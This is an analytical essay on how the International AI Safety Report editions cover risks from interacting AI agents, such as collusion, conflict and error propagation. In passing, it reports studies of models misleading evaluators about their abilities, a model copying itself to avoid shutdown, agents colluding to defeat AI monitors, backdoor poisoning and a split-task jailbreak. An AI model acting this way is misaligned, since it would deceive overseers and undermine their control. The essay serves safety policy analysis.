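# How the International AI Safety Report has covered risks from interacting AI agents

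## The Report and the three ways interacting agents can fail

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of general-purpose AI: models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and generating images. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the series, and about 30 governments back it. It is meant to give policymakers a common scientific account of what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how well the known safeguards work.

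Many of those risks involve a single AI system, such as a criminal misusing it or the system malfunctioning. Interacting-agent risks are harms that come from how several AI systems act on each other, and tests of each system alone can miss them. Who writes the series, and under what rules, partly determines how much space it gives these risks.

### Who writes the Report and who checks it

The series dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support it. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) writes that the UK government started the process, provided operational support and agreed that the scientists writing the text should have complete independence. The writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content, and the chair is ultimately responsible for it. The January 2025 edition drew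 on 96 experts, counting both writers and advisers, and the February 2026 edition drew on more than 100.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review process for the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The senior advisers are prominent researchers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose products the Report assesses see a draft before publication. The writers consider all comments and use them where they think appropriate.

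Governments take part through the panel. For January 2025, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member. For February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations and the same three organisations. The United States had a member on the first panel but not the second. The panel advises on the Report but does not approve it. Its members gave only technical feedback, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), and neither they nor the Report endorse any particular policy. Under the formal rules, then, a thin passage on some risk reflects the writers' judgement rather than a government's veto, though the rules don't settle how much a government's comments influence the text in practice.

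The Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. It can note that developers test AI systems one by one, but under its own rule it cannot urge governments to require joint tests. The lack of such a call in an edition is therefore not a gap in its coverage of interacting agents.

### Five publications, May 2024 to February 2026

| Date | Publication | Subject and occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities, risks and safeguards; for the AI Seoul Summit |
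| January 2025 | First edition | The same three subjects in full; ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | Capabilities, emerging risks and risk management; ahead of the India AI Impact Summit |

Key updates are short reports published between full editions on matters that have changed quickly. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the organisers introduced them because the field moves too fast for a single annual report. Work on the text of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the second covers evidence published before December 2025. The most detailed classification of interacting-agent risks, which supplies the terms below, came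 out on 19 February 2025, a few weeks after the first edition.

### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, often with tools, under little or no human oversight. For example, an agent told to tidy a spreadsheet and send it to the team would open the file, edit it and send the email. A chatbot that only answers a question is not an agent. In the 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues list handing tasks to other agents among the things an agent may do, and the January 2025 definition also mentions delegation.

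In a multi-agent system, two or more AI agents interact. They may adapt to each other, cooperate or compete. One operator can run all of them, as when a lead agent divides a literature review among subagents. They can also have different owners, as when one person's shopping agent bargains with a seller's agent. Whether the agents share a goal depends largely on who owns them, and it is the first question in classifying how their interactions can fail.

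### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The classification comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether the people affected want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and cooperation is wanted, but they still fail to cooperate. Two agents that each want to win the same prize don't have the same goal, because their interests are opposed, whereas teammates who win or lose together do. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but a mixture leads to crashes, even though every driver wants to avoid them.

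Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another copy on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then put both in the same simulated traffic. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, the result shows how the failure works but not how often it would happen on a real road.

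Conflict happens when agents have different goals that partly overlap, cooperation would help, and they fail to reach it. The term is wider here than in ordinary speech. It takes in lawsuits and wars, and also overfishing, where nobody attacks anybody. What unites these cases is that every party could have done at least as well some other way. Write $u_i(x)$ for how well an outcome $x$ serves agent $i$. The agents are in conflict if they end up at $x$ although some other outcome $y$ was possible with

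$$u_i(y) \geq u_i(x) \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ and } u_j(y) > u_j(x) \text{ for at least one agent } j.$$

Economists say that such an $x$ lies off the Pareto frontier. If the agents' goals are completely opposed, whatever one gains another loses and no such $y$ exists, so Hammond and colleagues leave this case out of the category.

Their everyday example is restaurant booking. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose in the evening, and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user. But if every assistant does it, restaurants may well start to demand deposits or stop taking bookings, which leaves all the diners worse off than if each had booked one table. Each assistant does what its user wants. Making an agent faithful to its user therefore does not remove conflict, because the agent also takes on its user's rivalries.

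Escalation is a form of conflict in which each agent's response provokes a stronger one from the other. Military escalation is the gravest case that Hammond and colleagues class as conflict. It fits the definition above because two states that slide into a war neither wanted have reached an outcome that both rank below some settlement they could have had. The speed of AI systems could make the slide faster. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI might also have the opposite effect, since a well-built system could weigh more information than a frightened commander and judge its own uncertainty better.

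Collusion is cooperation that people do not want because it harms others or defeats a safeguard. For example, around 2017 many German filling stations began using software that adjusted prices automatically. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors, so drivers paid more. The researchers interpreted this as the algorithms adapting towards collusion. But such software is not general-purpose AI, so some of the best real-world evidence on collusion comes from systems that the Report does not cover.

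The legal concept of collusion is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it may make little sense to ask whether a pricing program intended anything, and agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Agents can also collude outside markets and without having rival interests. For example, developers increasingly propose having one AI system check another's work, and this safeguard fails if the two cooperate.

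The 2026 glossary only partly matches this scheme. Its entry for miscoordination is nearly the same as the definition above. Its entry for collusion includes secrecy in the definition, while Hammond and colleagues treat secrecy as typical but not essential. The glossary has no entries for conflict or escalation.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect this of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and could get worse as agents become more capable. If they are right, an assessment that treats every interaction failure as a lack of reliability will best cover the kind of failure most likely to fade as agents improve.

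Two other problems can arise whatever the agents' goals are. In error propagation, one agent passes on a mistake and others build on it. In correlated failure, several agents fail together because they share a model, a tool or data. Hammond and colleagues classify both as network effects, one of seven risk factors that can lead to the three failures.

### Why testing each agent alone can miss these failures

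Before release, a developer typically tests an agent alone, by giving it a set of tasks or having people try to make it misbehave. Both models in the driving experiment could pass such a test, since each follows the rules of its own country correctly and the fault exists only in the pair. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, though either one would have seemed unremarkable on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model whose safeguards had been removed. When asked to produce code with security holes, the single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination succeeded 43% of the time. A human attacker divided up the work, so the experiment is no evidence that agents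 would team up on their own, but it does show that a clean result for each model is little evidence that the two are safe together.

Joint testing is rare partly because it is difficult. Twenty agents make 190 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or more. A developer would also need access to competitors' agents, which commercial secrecy makes hard to get. Researchers have not settled which chains of events the tests should look for. In February 2025, the case for urgency also rested partly on a forecast. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the classification, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

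### What counts as coverage

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and the same rule works for deciding which of the Report's passages on AI agents concern their interaction. It covers the case where one agent gives a wrong figure to a second agent, which then bases a decision on it. An agent that loses track of its own task is excluded, because that is only a problem of its own reliability.

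Five features of a passage show how much weight the writers gave it. The first is its place in the Report, which may be a section of its own, a few paragraphs in a section on something else, a table row or a glossary entry. The second is its length in words. The third is whether its point appears in the executive summary, since a minister with ten minutes will read little else. The fourth is its sources. Their kind matters more than their number, because a harm in a deployed system, a laboratory experiment and a theoretical argument support very different conclusions, and repeated citations of one review add no new evidence. The fifth is the certainty the writers claim, from "has caused" through "can" to "may", together with any admission that evidence is scarce.

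Word counts need the most care to interpret. The key updates are much shorter than the full editions, and the 2026 edition has a narrower scope than its predecessor, so the same number of words can be a different share of the whole. Even as a share, a word count measures how much attention a topic gets, not how well it is covered. A hundred words that rest on a sound experiment and state its limits can be more useful to a policymaker than two pages of conjecture, and where little research exists, a short passage may be the honest way to cover a topic.

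## The first edition of January 2025 and its two key updates

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report published in May 2024, set the baseline for the series. It and the three publications that followed up to November 2025 each include material on AI agents or on several AI systems failing together, but none of the passages in the table describes agents that miscoordinate, collude or draw each other into conflict.

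| Document | Passage | Approximate length | Matter | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Paragraph in the section on market concentration and single points of failure | 110 words | Institutions that rely on one AI system fail together | "could", "may" |
| January 2025 | Key finding on agents | 65 words | Agents can delegate, and better ones bring more benefits and more risks | "would" |
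| October 2025 | Sentence on autonomous operation | 30 words | New methods for agents to coordinate with other agents | "proposed", "would allow" |
| November 2025 | Passage on identity and accountability | 165 words | Ways to trace an agent and its user after harm | "too early to assess" |

### The interim report, May 2024

The interim report leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other international forums. This excludes escalation between weapons that are themselves AI agents, but not escalation between states whose officials consult a general-purpose model. The report also doesn't assess the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few similar ones, but it does draw on evidence about such systems. It could therefore have cited the study of pricing software at German filling stations while staying within its scope.

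The International AI Safety Report also committed to using high-quality sources, and one of its criteria is influence in the scientific community. Young research areas do badly on this criterion because their papers have had little time to gain influence. But the report also promised to point out gaps in the literature, hoping to encourage research. A statement that scientists knew little about how general-purpose agents affect each other would have fitted that promise.

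The first edition treats agents mostly as a cross-cutting risk factor, meaning something that makes several risks more likely or more severe. A person who asks a chatbot for computer code has to run it themselves, whereas an agent can run the code or operate a web browser on its own. According to the report, developers want this because it makes work faster and cheaper, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to notice mistakes and lets criminals automate more of a crime. The agents of early 2024 were unreliable on tasks with many steps, but within a few months accuracy on two hard benchmarks had risen to 2.2 and 7.1 times that of strong baselines built on GPT-4.

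In this account, what changes when an agent acts is that a person drops out. The writers do not ask who is on the other side. If a buyer and a seller both hand a negotiation to agents, two people drop out, and each agent then faces a counterpart that its developer may never have tested it against. None of the seven technical risk factors covers this. Besides autonomy, they are:

- a range of uses too wide to test
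- developers' poor understanding of how their models work inside
- goals that differ from the ones developers intended
- rapid release to very large numbers of users
- immature methods of assessing risk
- harmful behaviour that persists despite debugging

All of these are properties of one system, its release or the people who build it.

The section on loss of control, which covers scenarios where society can no longer constrain advanced agents, likewise considers only the relationship between AI and people. It cites mathematical models in which idealised agents with good planning ability resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because these actions help them reach their goals. It is cautious about applying these results to real systems, since most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals of the systems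 they build. The section doesn't discuss the possibility that two agents gathering resources may well want the same ones, which could lead to conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

One sentence in that section mentions case studies in which AI systems learned, without prompting, to induce false beliefs "in others" because this helped them reach a goal. The others could include AI systems, but the report uses the cases as weak evidence about human control, so the sentence adds little about how AI agents interact.

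The interim report does describe conflict in the technical sense, but between companies and between governments. Developers competing for market share may release models quickly and spend too little on safety, and a company that adopts strict standards on its own risks falling behind. Governments face a similar temptation to attract AI companies with lax rules. The structure is close to that of the restaurant-booking example, with firms and states in place of AI assistants.

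The executive summary explains that tests miss hazards because AI systems may behave differently in different circumstances, with different users, or after adjustments to their components. Different circumstances include the presence of another AI system, but a minister who read only the summary would have no reason to think of that. In the summary and in the sections on loss of control, systemic risks and cross-cutting factors, the only passages about several AI systems failing together concern single points of failure.

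### Single points of failure

The interim report covers single points of failure, components whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them, in its discussion of market concentration. According to the report, few companies can build a leading model because development costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Large models then attract more customers, which lowers the cost of serving each one and generates data that can improve the models further. Banks, hospitals and defence organisations may therefore come to rely on the same few systems, and one bug, bias or cyberattack could affect all of them at once.

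The interim report gives two main scenarios. In one, an attacker floods a widely used AI service with requests and disrupts public infrastructure that relies on it. In the other, several banks rely on the same model and inadvertently make similar choices, which could destabilise a market. Researchers had proposed both scenarios, and the report cites no case of either happening. The section has firmer evidence on bias, since popular image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion show demographic biases across occupations. This supports the claim that a dominant model can spread one flaw to many places, but it doesn't show how likely a simultaneous failure is. The risk also appears in the executive summary, making it the interim report's most prominent passage on multiple AI systems.

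What the section describes is correlated failure. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system that makes a disastrous decision with a probability of 1% on a bad day. On average 0.1 banks fail on such a day, whatever the systems have in common. If the ten systems err independently, the chance that all ten fail together is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20},$$

which is practically zero. If all ten banks run the same model and it errs for all of them at once, the chance is 1%. Sharing a model leaves the average number of failures unchanged and makes the worst case vastly more likely.

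Nothing in that calculation requires the banks' systems to affect one another. They could run in ten countries with no contact. Interaction means that what one agent does changes what another does, and there is a simple way to separate the two. Write $A$ and $B$ for the failures of two agents, and $do(A)$ for a case where someone makes the first agent fail on purpose, for example by unplugging it. With a shared flaw and no contact,

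$$P(B \mid A) > P(B), \quad \text{but} \quad P(B \mid do(A)) = P(B).$$

If two agents share a flaw but don't interact, seeing the first fail is evidence that the second may fail too, though unplugging the first has no effect on the second. If they do interact, unplugging one can make the other fail. Then $P(B \mid do(A))$, the probability that the second agent fails when the first is made to fail, no longer equals $P(B)$.

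The difference matters because a government that protects against single points of failure could make miscoordination worse. Banks that use different models are less exposed to a shared flaw, but in the driving experiment the trouble arose because the two models followed different conventions. The two risks also need different tests. Examining a shared model on its own can in principle reveal its flaw, whereas examining each driving model on its own could not have revealed the problem.

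The banking scenario mixes the two problems. A shared model explains why the banks sell at the same moment, but a downward spiral also requires the sales to push prices down and the lower prices to make the banks' systems sell again. The agents are then affecting one another through the market. The report goes from synchronised decisions to unstable markets within a single clause, without describing the steps between. That clause is the closest these sections come to interacting-agent risk in the full sense.

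### The first edition, January 2025

The January 2025 edition kept this section under almost the same title. It takes up about five pages (123 to 127), compared with fewer than two in the interim report. But the whole report also grew, with its conclusion moving from page 83 to page 214, so market concentration and single points of failure still took up only about 2% of it.

The risk chapter still groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it has a new section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The separate part on cross-cutting risk factors is gone, and the chapter on risk management has a part on general technical and societal challenges. The document grew by some 130 pages, but no section is devoted to interacting agents. The table of contents can't rule out a brief mention elsewhere, such as under reliability or monitoring.

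The first edition gave agents more prominence. In his foreword, Bengio cites companies' investment in agents as an example of what had changed since the Bletchley summit. A bullet near the top of the key findings covers agents and defines them as systems that can "act, plan, and delegate". The interim report's section on loss of control had described agents as interacting with the world, planning ahead and pursuing goals. The new definition adds delegation, which involves a second party that may be another agent.

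Delegation is also where error propagation can begin. Suppose a lead agent sends a piece of work down a chain of five agents. Each gets its part right nine times out of ten, builds on whatever it receives and checks nothing. The chance that the final result is right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Every agent would pass a test that demanded 90% accuracy, and the chain would still fail about four times in ten. Real chains can fail less often if agents catch each other's mistakes, or more often if one agent's confident error leads the next to make a new one. The key finding covers none of this. Its example of what sophisticated agents could do is completing longer projects on a computer, and it mentions "additional risks" without naming any.

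The first edition could not have included the classification by Hammond and colleagues, which was published after the edition and more than two months after writing had ended. Some late additions were possible. In January, Bengio added a chair's note about o3, an OpenAI model whose early test results came out after the text had closed. He warned that the risk assessments should be read with o3's gains in mind, and named cyberattacks, biological attacks, the labour market, loss of control and energy use among the matters affected.

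The January 2025 publication date explains why the first edition has no classification of risks from interacting agents better than it explains why there is no section on them. Studies of collusion and escalation between language models were already available in 2024, and the report's scope included future systems more capable than those of the day, so the writers could have covered these failures before they occurred in deployed products. But a synthesis works best where someone has already organised the research. Without an existing classification, the writers would have had to construct one, and it is understandable that they concentrated on risks with a larger literature.

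### The First Key Update, October 2025

The October 2025 update does not cite the classification, although the classification had been out for almost eight months and the update cites papers from as late as September. The update's remit may explain the omission. Bengio describes the remit as the areas with especially significant changes since January 2025, which were the capabilities of general-purpose AI and their implications for several critical risks. The part on risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and cyber defence, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The test for all of these was whether significant new evidence had emerged.

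The update presents groups of agents as a technical advance. Researchers had proposed methods that would let agents break goals into smaller tasks, coordinate with several other agents and keep a memory over longer projects. The update's sources for this include *AgentsNet* (Grötschla et al., 2025) and *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah et al., 2025). According to the update, agents that could plan and carry out long tasks mostly did so in controlled environments.

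Five of the 168 references in the October update have "multi-agent" in their titles, and the update cites four of them for what AI can do. Two of these are the papers on coordination, one supports a sentence on software development, and one supports a sentence on medical research. The fifth is *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025). Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to accept human correction. The update cites this paper for the statement that researchers are working on keeping AI systems responsive to human oversight, and doesn't mention games between agents there. The October update therefore cited work on how agents behave towards each other, but used it to support other points.

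The remit would have allowed a passage on risks from interacting agents. The January edition had no section on AI companions, which are systems designed to form lasting personal relationships with users. The October update gave them one while conceding that their risks remained underexplored, so a subject did not need an earlier section to be included. It did not need real-world evidence either. The part on monitoring rests on what Bengio calls a small number of demonstrations, mostly in laboratories, in which models could tell that they were being evaluated or misled evaluators about their abilities. The driving experiment and Jones and colleagues' combination of a safe model with an unsafe one are also laboratory evidence.

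There is a better defence of the omission. Some companion services reported tens of millions of active users, and there were reported cases of self-harm. Agents were doing limited jobs such as web search, software development and trip planning, and not doing them very well. The update has the figures:

- The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated small software firm.
- They completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation.
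- The best model succeeded at 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or making a purchase.

With only a few pages, the writers could reasonably leave collusion between such agents for later. Omitting error propagation is much harder to defend, because unreliable agents have more mistakes to pass on. On balance, the remit explains why a passage would have been short, but not why there was none. The more likely reason is a judgement about priorities, which the writers were free to make.

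The part on monitoring shows the same judgement. It considers a human evaluator facing one model that may be underperforming on purpose. Researchers hoped to catch this by reading the model's intermediate reasoning, although the International AI Safety Report warns that stated reasoning does not always match the real process. With several agents, the evaluator would also have to read the messages between them and decide whether a message that looks harmless is harmless given the information another agent already has. This is a harder version of a problem the report already covers, and the report could have mentioned it in one more sentence.

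### The Second Key Update, November 2025

The November update describes how researchers, companies and governments manage risk, and which technical safeguards they use. It leaves most descriptions of the risks themselves to the October update, so it does not explain how agents come to collude. But it also has no passage on safeguards against collusion, which would fall within its scope, or on miscoordination, conflict or escalation between agents.

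The passage closest to this topic is about identifying agents. Agents can make purchases, send emails and run code, so after something goes wrong an investigator needs to know which system acted and on whose authority. The report describes three proposals: a secure digital identity for each agent, which others can verify and audit; an identifier for each instance of a system, which would tell apart two conversations with the same model; and explicit permissions from the user, together with a log of what the agent did. The report considers all three to be at an early stage, with open problems of cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering.

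Such tools would help to investigate harms from interaction, but they best fit cases with one agent and one responsible user. When two pricing programs bid up the biology textbook on Amazon, identifiers would have led an investigator to both sellers, but neither program was at fault on its own. Combined logs would have shown how the price climbed but would not have stopped it, and the proposals don't settle who should hold logs that cover two owners.

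The passage relies on three works, and the writers thank an author or editor of each for comments on the update. Tobin South edited one and co-wrote another, and Markus Anderljung co-wrote the third. This is normal for a review that asks specialists for feedback, and it doesn't show that either man proposed the passage. It does suggest one way a small topic can get into a short document.

A much larger part of the update concerns defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Developers first train a model to refuse harmful requests, then filter its inputs and outputs, then monitor it after release. The update compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful outputs independently, only 0.1% get through all three. If all three share a blind spot, up to 10% get through.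 The update acknowledges that an attacker who tailors an attack to each layer can defeat several of them. It doesn't discuss the possibility that layers built on the same model would share weaknesses even without such an attack.

Some safeguards are themselves AI systems. The November update mentions research that gives AI models tools to find and correct errors in a model's responses, so that one system's judgement helps to train another. Collusion between the two systems would defeat this safeguard, so the topic of collusion falls within the November update's scope. Of all the omissions in the two updates, this is the hardest to explain by how they divided their topics.

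The figures on attacks also come from tests of one model at a time. In a prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model input designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had fallen over time, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. An agent that works with others also receives input from them, so an attacker who controls one agent can use its messages to attack the next. Tests of a single model can't measure how far such an attack would spread. Data poisoning raises the older problem of a single point of failure. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model of any size misbehave when a particular prompt triggers it, and every agent built on that model could inherit the weakness. The International AI Safety Report doesn't extend either finding to groups of agents.

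Only one of the update's 175 references has "multi-agent" in its title, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* by Peigné and colleagues (2025), which according to its subtitle concerns the trade-off between security and collaboration in multi-agent systems. The update cites it, alongside a paper on reasoning models, for the general point that making AI safer can make it less useful. The classification by Hammond and colleagues is again missing from the references, although Hammond co-wrote two other works on the list, including one of the three on identity.

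The update surveys current practice, and developers may have had few safeguards against failures between agents for it to describe. That probably explains much of its thin coverage of the subject. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, and these concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. However, the update does discuss proposals as untested as agent identities, as well as gaps in several other safeguards. It also says that it leaves out society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which the 2026 edition will cover, but it gives no such notice about interacting agents.

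## What the 2026 edition says about interacting agents

In one sentence of section 2.2.1 of the second edition, "Reliability challenges", Bengio and colleagues name miscoordination, conflict and collusion between AI agents, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues had set out a year earlier. Neither of the 2025 key updates contained such a sentence. The section has seven more passages on interacting agents.

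### Eight passages, about one page

Section 2.2.1 takes up five pages, or about 4% of the 132 pages between the start of the introduction and the conclusion. The eight passages have about 345 words, excluding headings and reference numbers. That is roughly a fifth of the section, or about one page, and less than 1% of the edition's main text. The first edition had five pages on market concentration and single points of failure.

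| Place in section 2.2.1 | Words | Matter | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information, third bullet | 14 | Errors spread and grow between agents | "can" |
| Opening paragraph | 14 | Miscoordination, conflicts, undesired collusion | No hedge |
| Table of reliability issues | 22 | Agents fail to manage a shared resource | "documented" |
| Subsection on multi-agent systems | 126 | Error propagation, correlated failure | "can", "may"; evidence "limited" |
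| Updates | 30 | Standards for communication between agents | No hedge |
| Evidence gaps | 68 | Whether older research applies; collusion and correlated failure | "unclear", "limited" |
| Mitigations | 40 | Monitoring of exchanges between agents | "would allow" |
| Challenges for policymakers | 31 | Liability | "may be hard" |

The subsection has six sentences. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes new kinds of reliability failure to poor coordination or conflict between agents, which may have shared or individual goals. In its only example, the agents share a goal. A lead agent splits a literature review among subagents that work in parallel, which is efficient but lets errors spread.

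How far an error spreads depends on which agent makes it. If a subagent misreads the papers on one aspect of the question, the error affects only that part, at least until the lead agent combines the parts. If the lead agent misunderstands the question, every subagent works on the wrong task.

The key-information bullet contains the stronger claim that errors can "propagate and amplify", but the subsection never explains "amplify". One way to make it precise is to define $m$ as the average number of new errors that each error causes among the agents that use it. One initial error then leads to an average of $m^n$ errors at step $n$. By the fifth step, that average is about 0.03 if $m = 0.5$ and 32 if $m = 2$. Errors can propagate whenever $m$ is above zero, but they amplify only if it is above one, which depends on how many agents reuse each output and how many of them check it. Policymakers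 would want to know whether $m$ is typically above one, but the edition gives no estimate.

The row in the table of reliability issues names miscoordination and conflict, and its example is a failure to manage shared resources because individual incentives clash with collective welfare. Suppose five agents fish the same lake for five owners. One more tonne is worth 10 to the agent that catches it and does damage worth 30 to the stock, which all five share equally. That agent gains 10 and bears only 6 of the damage, so it goes ahead. If all five go ahead, each gains 10 and loses 30. With a benefit $b$ to the agent, total damage $C$ and $n$ agents, this happens whenever

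$$\frac{C}{n} < b < C.$$

No value of $b$ satisfies both conditions for a single agent, so testing one agent alone could never produce the failure. This makes the row the section's clearest case of a true interaction failure. However, the row's example shows only conflict, although its label also names miscoordination. In the label, "conflict" means a type of failure, but in the example it means the clash of incentives that causes the failure.

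The table and the subsection do not mention collusion. The opening paragraph states without qualification that multi-agent systems bring failures through miscoordination, conflicts or "undesired collusion", which makes collusion seem as well established as the other two. Under evidence gaps, the report calls collusion a concern that "some researchers have raised" and notes that empirical evidence on it remains limited. This later description is closer to the writers' view, since they left collusion out of a table whose caption calls its contents documented. The section does not mention escalation between agents.

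The 2026 report describes the evidence as limited in two places. In the subsection, this applies to failures "in deployed systems", so laboratory evidence could still exist. The statement about collusion and correlated failure has no such qualification and could mean that experiments are scarce too. The table's caption also leaves this distinction unclear. The table lists the shared-resource failure and a legal brief that cited a non-existent precedent under one heading, without marking which problems occurred in real use.

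In two sentences on older research, the 2026 edition says that researchers have studied the reliability of multi-agent systems in conventional software and earlier forms of AI, but that it is unclear whether their results apply to agents built on language models. This caution is fair, though it also casts doubt on field evidence such as the study of German filling stations.

In the passage on standards, Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Agent2Agent and Agent Payments protocols and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which set common rules for how agents communicate with tools or with each other. They present these as a development of the past year and don't link them to the failures named a few paragraphs earlier, though there is a link. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent need a payment standard and have different goals, whereas a lead agent and its subagents share an operator and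 hardly need one.

The last two passages concern what to do after something goes wrong. Monitoring of agents' exchanges with tools and with other agents would help oversight and the analysis of incidents, and ways to collect this information automatically are still a research topic. Liability is hard to assign in multi-agent settings because investigators may struggle to identify when and how a failure occurred. The earlier chain of five agents, each right nine times out of ten, gives a sense of the difficulty. If the final result is wrong, the probability that agent $k$ made the first mistake is

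$$\frac{0.9^{k-1} \times 0.1}{1 - 0.9^5},$$

which is 24% for the first agent and 16% for the fifth. An investigator with no records who blamed the likeliest culprit would be wrong about three times in four. Records of what each agent passed on would largely solve this. They would do much less for the lake, where no agent made a mistake.

### Interacting agents as a malfunction

Chapter 2 keeps the first edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues place interacting agents under malfunctions, specifically under reliability, which they define as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user".

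Some interaction failures fit this definition well. The operator of the literature-review agents wants a correct review, so a mistake that spreads among the agents is a failure by the operator's own standard. When the two driving models failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, this led to an outcome that no one involved wanted.

Conflict and collusion between agents with different owners don't fit well under reliability. Assistants that book every table in town do what their users want, and two sellers' pricing agents that settle on a high price serve their owners at the customers' expense. All of these agents are reliable by the edition's definition. The word "undesired" in "undesired collusion" doesn't resolve this, because the edition doesn't specify whose wishes count.

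The definition of systemic risk fits these cases better because the block bookings harm diners as a group only when most people have such an assistant. But the edition's part on systemic risks has only two sections, one on the labour market and one on human autonomy.

The next section, on loss of control, also falls under malfunctions but uses a broader standard. It defines an AI system as misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Judged by society's intentions, a pair of colluding pricing agents could be perfectly reliable and still misaligned. Bengio and colleagues don't apply that standard to groups of agents.

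There are still reasonable grounds for the placement. The 2026 edition states that its three categories overlap and don't cover every risk. Section 2.2.1 already deals with agents, so readers will look there for what can go wrong with them. And in the only multi-agent system the edition describes in any detail, a single operator runs everything, so "reliability" is the right word there.

The placement matters most for the remedies. Besides monitoring, the section lists adversarial training (exposing a model to difficult inputs while it learns), letting a model look up facts in an external database, further training for accuracy, and trial runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where failures do no harm. These measures mostly make an agent better at doing what its user asks, which would reduce error propagation because fewer mistakes would enter the chain. They would not help in the lake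 example, because an agent that serves its owner more faithfully catches at least as many fish. A sandbox could reveal conflict if several owners' agents shared it, but the section doesn't suggest this.

The section is also limited to unintended failures. A separate box covers prompt injection through websites or databases that an agent reads, and refers to the sections on cyberattacks and safeguards. A cartel that two companies deliberately ran through their agents would therefore fall outside the section's stated subject, although the harm to customers would be the same as if the agents had formed it on their own.

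### Loss of control and the number of systems

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which "one or more" general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition allows for several systems, but the rest of that section never describes them acting together.

The 2026 edition gives three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Each condition could hold for a group, but the report discusses all three for one system at a time. It lists seven relevant capabilities: acting as an agent, deception, inferring people's beliefs, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying itself. Coordination with other AI systems is not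 on the list, although the first entry includes delegating tasks.

The 2026 edition comes closest to discussing interacting agents when it covers copying, since a system that can replicate can produce a population of systems. It mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights. But it presents copying as a way for a system to persist, since copies elsewhere make it harder to shut down, and doesn't discuss whether the copies would work together or compete for the same computers.

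The omission affects one of the section's main reassurances. The 2026 edition says that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities, in sequence and over long periods, and judges that the systems of late 2025 could not do this. That judgement is about a single system doing everything, but a group of agents could share the work, as the safe and unsafe models did in Jones and colleagues' experiment, although there a human divided it up. The main uncertainty is whether agents would organise themselves this way and keep it up without losing track the way single agents did. The reassurance would be stronger if the edition had addressed this.

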